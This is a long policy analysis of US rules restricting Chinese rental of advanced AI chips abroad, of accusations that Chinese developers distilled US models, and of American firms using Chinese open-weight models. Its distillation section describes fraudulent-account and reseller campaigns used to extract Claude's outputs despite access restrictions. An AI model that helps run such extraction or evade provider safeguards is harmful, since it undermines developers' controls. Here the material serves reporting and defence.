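BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein describes both opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When BIS issued them, customers mostly rented computing power to run ordinary business software, and nobody was training AI models that the US government wanted to keep from China.

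By 2025 Chinese developers were renting chips on a large scale. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers. The Wall Street Journal described a deal in which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips and found a customer for them in INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The chips went to Jakarta, and the deal appears to have been legal.

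One argument for allowing such rentals is that the chips stay outside China, where the operator can cut off a customer or keep records for US officials. Nobody can do that with a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. The operator also keeps the hardware when the contract ends. However, a developer that rents chips to train a model can copy the weights home over the network, and cutting off its access afterwards does not recover them. The argument for rentals is therefore stronger for companies that only run finished models, because they need the chips for as long as they serve users.

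### What the new rule requires

The interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place because it regulates the chips rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. Officials review applications case by case. The rule applies to data centers in any foreign country, including close US allies such as Japan.

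The customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. A Dutch subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou counts as Chinese, so data centers and chip exporters must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

A significant volume is a TPP of more than 12,000,000, added up over the chips. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832:

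12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data center therefore crosses the threshold when it provides 758 of Nvidia's H200s or 334 of its B200s. Indosat's 2,300 chips would be about seven times the threshold.

The Diffusion Rule set a similar limit for a different purpose. Its exception for small amounts let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single buyer, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H200s, but the exception was not meant for Chinese companies.

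A small company could still train a useful model below the new limit. Judging by TPP, 757 H200s could repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in about five months, compared with under two for the original. That delay would be inconvenient for a developer in a hurry, and today's leading models need far more computing power than V3 did.

To stop customers from splitting a large order among several buildings, BIS also counts "linked data centers" together. These are networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as if they were one facility. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. The text is less clear on whether to add up the chips when two Chinese companies each rent 500 H200s in the same building. BIS writes of access for "an entity", which suggests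 counting each company separately, but the purpose of the rule suggests adding them together, and a careful operator would do so until BIS clarifies.

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator that bought chips for a permitted customer also needs a license before giving a Chinese customer access above the threshold, even if the Chinese customer had no part in the original sale.

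BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok or products for an online shop, because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat. But the same chips can also train language models, and an operator that rents out whole machines usually can't see which its customer is doing.

A separate provision against smuggling now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this provision if the exporter files regular reports, but they are not exempt from section 744.24. An American cloud company in Singapore would therefore still need a license to buy chips for a large Chinese customer.

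BIS also made it harder to obtain Chinese-designed AI chips from foreign factories. Chipmakers and packagers must presume that an advanced chip falls under the AI controls unless they can show otherwise. Designers in countries subject to a license requirement now have fewer ways to overcome this presumption.

Finally, the bureau repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement for chips and the special classification for the weights of closed models. The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips.

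BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes the response of a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS put the rule into force before taking comments, which are due by January 19. Morrison Foerster expects companies to question the threshold and the way BIS combines data centers. It also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable. This uncertainty worries operators who relied on the old opinions, because a license for future rentals would not settle whether they had already broken the law.

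### A data center in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center with 2,000 H200s in Johor. A Chinese AI developer rents 1,000 of them and a German carmaker rents the rest. The Chinese developer's chips have a combined TPP of 15,832,000, which is over the threshold.

| What the operator wants to do | Does it need a license? |
|---|---|
| Keep serving the Chinese tenant with 1,000 chips | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |
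| Cut the Chinese tenant to 757 chips and keep them separate | No, under section 744.24 |
| Keep serving the German tenant with its present chips | No, if its ultimate parent is not Chinese |
| Buy more H200s for the German tenant | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| Give the German tenant's chips to the Chinese one later | Yes, if this takes the Chinese tenant above the threshold |

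If both tenants can draw on the same 2,000 chips, BIS could argue that the Chinese tenant has access to all of them. To prevent this, the operator would have to divide the hardware between them and enforce the division in software, which wastes some capacity whenever one tenant is busy and the other isn't.

The operator might decide that the Chinese tenant is not worth the trouble. An application takes time, officials may refuse it, and a bank that has lent money for the building will want to know what happens in February. The German tenant's new chips also need a license because of where the data center is, although nobody suspects the carmaker of training models for the Chinese army. The carmaker could avoid the license requirement by renting from an American cloud company across the road.

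### Reactions

Lenders reacted before BIS issued the rule. On November 13, when Malaysia was expecting new restrictions, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in the country had stopped. Nvidia then reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. According to Nanos and colleagues, Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and data centers with Chinese tenants tried to sell their Nvidia chips.

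Malaysia has a lot to lose, since data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. But some of that capacity was speculative. The former manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity for Chinese customers they did not yet have, to lock in the price.

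The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and asked Washington to clarify what they may still provide to third parties. After the Megaspeed listing, officials instructed data centers not to host or serve the seven companies. BIS had given Malaysia a strong incentive to cooperate by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further license requirements.

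Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on December 1. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept conditions on what American companies make there but would not stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips for their own markets, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. The two positions are compatible for now, because the rule restricts US technology, not Chinese investment. But they would allow Huawei to supply Chinese-owned data centers in Johor that can no longer get Nvidia chips, though Huawei can't yet meet demand in China.

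Singapore said it was reviewing the rule, and its authorities are still working with the United States on the Megaspeed investigation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the end of a loophole and said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Approved Chinese buyers had been able to buy the H200, which is one generation behind those chips, since January.

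Beijing has opposed US chip controls for years, and its Commerce Ministry condemned the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as an abuse of export controls. Yet the new rule helps Beijing get Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Chinese officials held back H200 imports for that purpose, but companies could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia instead. The new rule restricts these rentals, so more of the demand will go to Huawei and its Chinese competitors. Chinese developers are worse off, because they lose access to better chips than either government will let them have at home.

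### What remains open, and the bills in Congress

The largest legal gap is in the United States itself. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company is allowed to build a data center on American soil and use it from abroad. Section 744.24 deals with overseas data centers, so it does not stop this. An American site is less worrying than a hidden cluster in China because US authorities can inspect it and shut it down. But the location makes no difference to the aim of keeping Chinese developers short of computing power.

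A Chinese developer can also rent below the threshold from several unconnected operators. This is of limited use for one big training run, which needs its chips close together, but it works well for serving users or running many small experiments. The rule also doesn't address chips already smuggled into China, and it leaves a different kind of remote access, the use of finished models over a network, to other measures.

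The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling chip rentals. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS bases its controls, covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The bill would add remote access by foreign persons, so BIS could require a license for the rental itself without tying the control to an earlier shipment. That could include rentals of chips in the United States. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. BIS would still have to write rules under the new power, and American cloud companies would then have to check foreign customers whom they can currently serve freely.

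Other bills concern hardware supply. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, such a check might have exposed the dummy servers. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt US restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which would make it harder for Huawei to replace the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then will have to start again.

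## Distillation of US models and US measures against Chinese developers

A Chinese developer can benefit from American chips without buying or renting any. If it questions a US model and trains its own model on the answers, its model gains some of the abilities that the US company used computing power to develop. US companies and officials have accused six Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The US government has also penalized several Chinese AI companies since January 2025, but it gave other reasons.

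### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google gave distillation its name in 2015. In its classic form, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each possible answer. For language models, the answer is the next word, and a program adjusts the student's weights to make this number as small as possible:

loss = −Σ p(word) × log q(word)

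Here p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 percent and Sydney 8 percent. The student learns that Canberra is the right answer and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Paris.

Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces, not all the probabilities it calculates. A developer can still collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. The developer can also use the closed model to grade its own model's output or write training exercises for it.

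Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, a practice Anthropic calls legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation.

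DeepSeek's own report on R1 shows how well distillation can work. The company trained a mid-sized Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the resulting model solved 73 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead had the same Qwen model learn by trial and error, which cost more, it solved 47 percent.

But the student must already be a fairly capable model. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that weaker models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but improved little on tasks that the examples didn't cover. The teacher's answers also don't include its training code or a way to keep thousands of chips working in step.

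### The accusations and the evidence

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it didn't publish the evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees were using intermediaries to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

Later that month, Anthropic reported that it had found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, and some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic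 released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

This is hard to explain as ordinary use. Still, Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its attribution. Anthropic also saw only what the developers asked Claude, not how much their models improved as a result.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory in September, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, another Shanghai developer, had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of words, from US models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that Zhipu alone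 had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, but publish little that would let a reader check this. They list the US models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list cannot be right as written. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mistake is a reason for caution about their undocumented claims.

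### The replies

DeepSeek answered part of the charge in a paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025. It said it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not added them deliberately. Those answers could explain why V3 sometimes told users it was ChatGPT. The paper does not address the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported five months later. The other accused companies have said little in public.

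China's commerce ministry responded on July 27, 2026, to reports that US officials were considering sanctions over distillation. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a spokesperson called the US approach "AI hegemony" and said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. The ministry also said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. This charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it seems, because DeepSeek and some other Chinese developers permit distillation of their models. A stronger charge is that US developers trained their own models on books and web pages without asking the authors.

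The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out around the same time as the leading US ones. That timing would make those US models hard to copy, but a developer can learn from the previous generation or add a new model's answers late in training.

### How US companies try to prevent it

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies anywhere in the world that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries where it doesn't offer its models. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't become a customer, whatever it plans to use the models for. BIS took a similar approach to ownership a year later in its rule on rented chips.

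The ban mostly affects companies that are honest about who owns them. Distillers buy access from resellers under false identities, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Its other measures include stricter identity checks, software that looks for suspicious patterns across many accounts, and sharing information with other AI companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

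The three agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. But a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. Safety researchers are at particular risk, because they may also send thousands of similar prompts to see how a model behaves. Anthropic has already tightened its checks on security research programs, which distillers had used to open fraudulent accounts.

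### What the US government has done

| Date | Measure | Company | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Entity List | Zhipu | Helping to modernize China's military |
| July 24, 2026, published October 20 | Removal from civilian agencies' systems | DeepSeek | Security of government data |
| October 19, 2026 | Financial sanctions | Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities | Theft of Google's trade secrets |
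| November 24, 2026 | Entity List | Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore | Risk of diverting chips |

None of these measures is a penalty for distillation. By mid-October 2026 BIS had not put any company on the Entity List for it.

Zhipu's place on the Entity List doesn't cover every company it owns. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to apply such listings to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, but soon suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. If the three agencies are right, Zhipu took its billions of tokens while it was on the Entity List, so the listing did not prevent distillation.

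In October, China's commerce ministry protested the measures against DeepSeek and the companies accused of stealing trade secrets. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) dates the protest October 20, while Beijing Review's reprint (2026) gives October 21. The spokesperson objected that US civilian agencies had been ordered to stop using products "from Chinese companies", but the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

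The Department of Homeland Security issued that order in July under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 but did not publish it until October, as Nagle (2026) reports in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. The agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them, and remove both from their systems, though they could apply for exceptions. The order does not apply to private companies or to national security systems, which a separate law covers. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department was mainly worried that employees' prompts could end up on servers in China, where the authorities have wide powers to obtain them. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app but a weaker reason to avoid a copy of the model that an agency runs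 on its own computers. However, the department also warned that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses.

The trade-secret sanctions concern Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said Ding copied more than two thousand pages of Google's confidential files, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MiraclePlus, which invests in Chinese start-ups, had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a share in the company. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026).

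The State Department imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires at least five penalties from a list. The department first used the law in February, against a Russian broker of software exploits, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, freezes the five entities' property under US jurisdiction, blocks their bank transfers and bars Americans from making significant investments in them. The sanctions are in force, but people who already had dealings with the companies may wind down certain transactions until January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft*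 (2026).

This law would be harder to use against distillation. US trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, and a company that sells its model's answers to millions of customers can't easily call them secret. However, the law does not permit misrepresentation, and the distillers allegedly opened accounts under false names. The Entity List would be easier to use, because BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, and does not have to show theft.

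*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that BIS listed seven companies in the Megaspeed case, including the Alibaba subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. Alibaba itself is not on the list.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China concluded that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They drew partly on the three agencies' advisory, so their conclusion is not fully independent support. As a rough check, the table compares Anthropic's figures with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1. It also estimates the cost of the answers, assuming they averaged 5,000 tokens and Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens, the price of its mid-range models in 2025.

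| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Compared with 800,000 examples | Cost of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.2 times | $11,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 4 times | $255,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 16 times | $975,000 |

Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough exchanges with Claude to make a real difference to their models' skills in areas such as programming, at a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. The number of exchanges may exaggerate the effect, because a single programming task can take dozens of them. DeepSeek's total looks too small to have made much difference, and Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, came to a similar view at the time. But Anthropic counted only the exchanges with Claude that it detected, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models.

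The three agencies call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data the company got through distillation. Judging by the table, buying such data would probably add little to the cost. Distillation mainly saved DeepSeek money on research it would otherwise have had to do itself.

Chinese developers have also published work that they could not have copied from a model's answers. In 2024 DeepSeek described a way to compress the data a model stores about text it has already processed, so that a chip has less to fetch from memory. Moonshot published a method, based on an American researcher's work, that kept the training of Kimi K2 stable.

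DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a method of training by trial and error that many American researchers have since adopted. The model answers the same question several times, and a program scores each answer. Each score then becomes:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

If one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely. For mathematics, the program can compare the answer with the known solution, without a stronger model.

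DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1. OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model, o1, four months before R1 but hid most of the model's reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply collect it. OpenAI's Mark Chen wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This is strong evidence of original work because Chen was a senior researcher at the company that was accusing DeepSeek.

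No one has reliably estimated how much of the gap distillation closes. The average lag of seven months estimated by Epoch AI already includes whatever Chinese developers gained from distillation, and nobody knows how long it would be otherwise. The closest thing to an experiment began in late 2026, as US companies got better at blocking distillation. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The person also said that new restrictions on rented chips could delay the release until 2027, so the effects of the two measures will be hard to separate.

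This suggests that distillation saves Zhipu some time, but one anonymous account isn't enough to show that it saves most of the seven months. On November 23 the company still released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with what it says is a more efficient design. The evidence supports the conclusion that distillation helps Chinese developers catch up faster in particular skills, but not the agencies' stronger claim that it is the core of what all six do. That claim would become more convincing if Chinese models fell much further behind after US companies had blocked most distillation, while Chinese developers still had enough chips.

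### Why the charge matters for export controls

If distillation is only a breach of contract, it is up to the model's developer to respond, by closing the account or suing. Treating it as a leak of technology gives the government a reason to decide who may use American models at all. In June 2026, US officials treated access to two Anthropic models as an export.

A control of this kind is harder to design than one on chips. BIS can set a performance threshold for chips, but answers from Claude are useful for training only in large numbers. A government would need to know who was behind each account and add up their use across several companies and many resellers. Strict limits would also affect foreign businesses that have no interest in building models.

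Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more necessary. It says that a developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects, and that without distillation people would see that the controls are working. The first point is sound, although distillation also lets a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. The second makes the controls hard to judge, because if strong Chinese models are evidence of distillation and weak ones are evidence of a chip shortage, almost any result supports the controls.

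Anthropic also says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them, especially if the developer publishes the weights. A distilled model can learn to refuse harmful requests if its developer includes refusals in the training examples, but distillation does not copy the filters and monitoring that Anthropic runs around Claude. A developer would have to build its own, whether or not it had used distillation.

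## Western companies that build on Chinese open-weight models

American companies use Chinese models to answer customers, check software and build their own products. Export controls do not prevent this because they restrict what leaves the United States, not what Americans download. In April 2026, the House committees on homeland security and on China began investigating the practice. They started with the travel company Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. They published a joint report on November 20.

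### What the three companies did

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen because it is "fast and cheap". The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) gives his remark about relying on Qwen as the main reason for House Republicans' investigation of Airbnb.

According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators it runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Such work suits a cheap model because the volume is large, each task is short, and a slightly clumsy summary does little harm.

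DoorDash used Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to help check its engineers' code. Co-founder Andy Fang wrote in a July 6 post that the company gave the easier work to Kimi and the harder work to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. One model, the "scout", reads a proposed change and flags suspicious places. A second model investigates them and drops any unfounded concerns.

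DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 each to run. That threshold is low, so some of the 25 may have been little more than experiments. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. DoorDash therefore can't have paid for Moonshot's own online service, and presumably ran Kimi itself or through another company.

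Anysphere went furthest by turning a Chinese model into a product under its own name. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a programming model based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose K2.5 after comparing several models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, whether they could keep track of a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which keeps it fairly cheap to serve.

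Cursor first trained K2.5 further on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then had the model attempt programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and rewarded the better attempts. For this it used a variant of GRPO, the method that DeepSeek developed, but left out the division by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are all correct, three score 1.00 and the fourth scores 0.98 because it took slightly too long. The average is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.0087:

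with the division: (0.98 − 0.995) ÷ 0.0087 = −1.73

without it: 0.98 − 0.995 = −0.015

The original formula would give the slow attempt the same penalty as the only wrong answer among four. Cursor's version gives it a small penalty, roughly in proportion to the fault.

Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. A developer discovered the connection from an identifier in the service's responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission, and Moonshot said Cursor had permission through Fireworks AI, a US company that hosts models. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot. That would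 make Composer 2 more than a relabeled Kimi, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from each company. Cursor also avoided the failed experiments that Moonshot had to pay for.

Cursor used the same Kimi base for its next model, Composer 2.5. A shortage of computing power, which US policy tries to impose on Chinese developers, had led Cursor to build on a Chinese model, and it could stop depending on Kimi once it had enough chips. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台* (2026) reports that the two companies were training a new model from scratch on more than 100,000 chips. When the purchase closed in August, Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of their work together.

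### How widely companies use Chinese models

Most open-weight models are available on Hugging Face, a US website where developers publish and download them. Red Hot Cyber's *China surpasses US in open-source AI models* (2025) reports that in November 2025 researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for 17 percent of downloads over the previous year, more than American ones for the first time. The House committees put the Chinese share at 41 percent a year later. The rise is probably real, but the two studies may have counted differently.

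Download counts are also a poor guide to how much a model is used. Some companies' systems download a model again each time they start a server, while Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it hundreds of thousands of times a day. The number of derivatives, or models made by modifying another model, is a better guide to what developers like to work with. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, but many derivatives on the site are compressed copies or hobby projects that hardly anyone uses.

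OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, measures use in tokens. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports that DeepSeek's share there doubled from about 9 percent in January 2026 to 18 percent in June. But the marketplace attracts developers who compare prices and switch models easily. Its figures leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes the Chinese share look too high. They also leave out companies that run models on their own servers, which makes it look too low.

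Li also cites Ramp, which manages business spending and named DeepSeek one of its fastest-growing software vendors in June. Spending data can show which companies pay for DeepSeek's service, but it would show Airbnb and DoorDash spending nothing on Chinese models.

The most quoted figure, that 80 percent of American start-ups use Chinese models, comes from a remark by an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. As the newsletter Memorandum explains, the remark covered only start-ups that pitched with open-weight models. If a quarter of start-ups used open models, the figure for all start-ups would be 20 percent. That would still be a large share for technology that was barely known in the United States before 2025, but most start-ups would be using American models.

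### What the savings amount to

DoorDash published unusually detailed results from DashBench, its test of AI code reviewers on 105 past code changes. The table shows the estimated yearly cost, based on those results, of checking 10,000 changes a week, which is roughly DoorDash's volume according to daily.dev's *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*. Serious bugs are the 176 that at least one tested system found and that DoorDash rated critical or high.

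| Scout and reviewer | Serious bugs found | Cost per change | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | $3.91 | $2.03 million |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 52% | $2.35 | $1.22 million |
| Kimi K2.6 and Claude Fable 5 | 78% | $3.81 | $1.98 million |
| GPT-5.5 alone, without a scout | 52% | $0.75 | $0.39 million |

When DoorDash ran the test, it was using Claude Sonnet with Opus as the reviewer. With Kimi in place of Sonnet, it would have saved about $800,000 a year and found almost the same share of serious bugs, but missed more minor ones. The pair that Fang announced, Kimi with Fable 5, saves only about $50,000 but finds many more serious bugs. Much of that improvement probably comes from Fable 5, since Kimi did no better than Sonnet when Opus was the reviewer. DoorDash published no result for Sonnet with Fable 5, so this can't be checked directly.

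The cheapest option in the table is GPT-5.5 alone, an American model. It found about as many serious bugs as the first pair at a fifth of the cost, but it caught fewer of the critical ones and very few minor ones. A company can therefore save money by changing how it uses models as well as whose models it uses.

List prices suggest larger savings than many customers will get. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives the price of Composer 2.5 as $0.50 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for input that the system has stored from an earlier step, and $2.50 for output. Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are $3, $0.30 and $15. Suppose a coding task involves a million tokens of input, 90 percent of them stored, and 10,000 tokens of output:

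Composer 2.5: 0.1 × $0.50 + 0.9 × $0.20 + 0.01 × $2.50 = $0.26

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.1 × $3 + 0.9 × $0.30 + 0.01 × $15 = $0.72

Claude costs six times as much for new input and output, but less than three times as much for the whole task, because a coding tool rereads the same files and the price gap is smaller for repeated input. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's small surcharge for storing text and assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, which they rarely do.

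Flo Crivello, who runs the San Francisco start-up Lindy.ai, told the US broadcaster NPR that moving from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 had cut the cost of running the company's AI assistants to a tenth. Lindy had been paying Anthropic more than it spent on the salaries of over two dozen employees.

### Separate risks and how to reduce them

The clearest danger is that prompts end up in China, the concern behind the Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek. This risk arises when a business uses a Chinese developer's own online service. The committees accept that running the weights on American servers greatly reduces it. Weights are only numbers and cannot send data, but the software that runs them can, so a careful company also checks that software and blocks connections it doesn't need.

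A Chinese model behaves the same way when an American company hosts it on domestic servers. Chinese rules require AI services for the public to reflect "socialist core values", and a model trained to comply may give slanted or evasive answers in an American product. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. In a letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee argued that Qwen has "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same rules. This claim goes too far, since CrowdStrike tested a different developer's model. The problem would also matter more for Cursor's product, which writes code, than for Airbnb's summaries.

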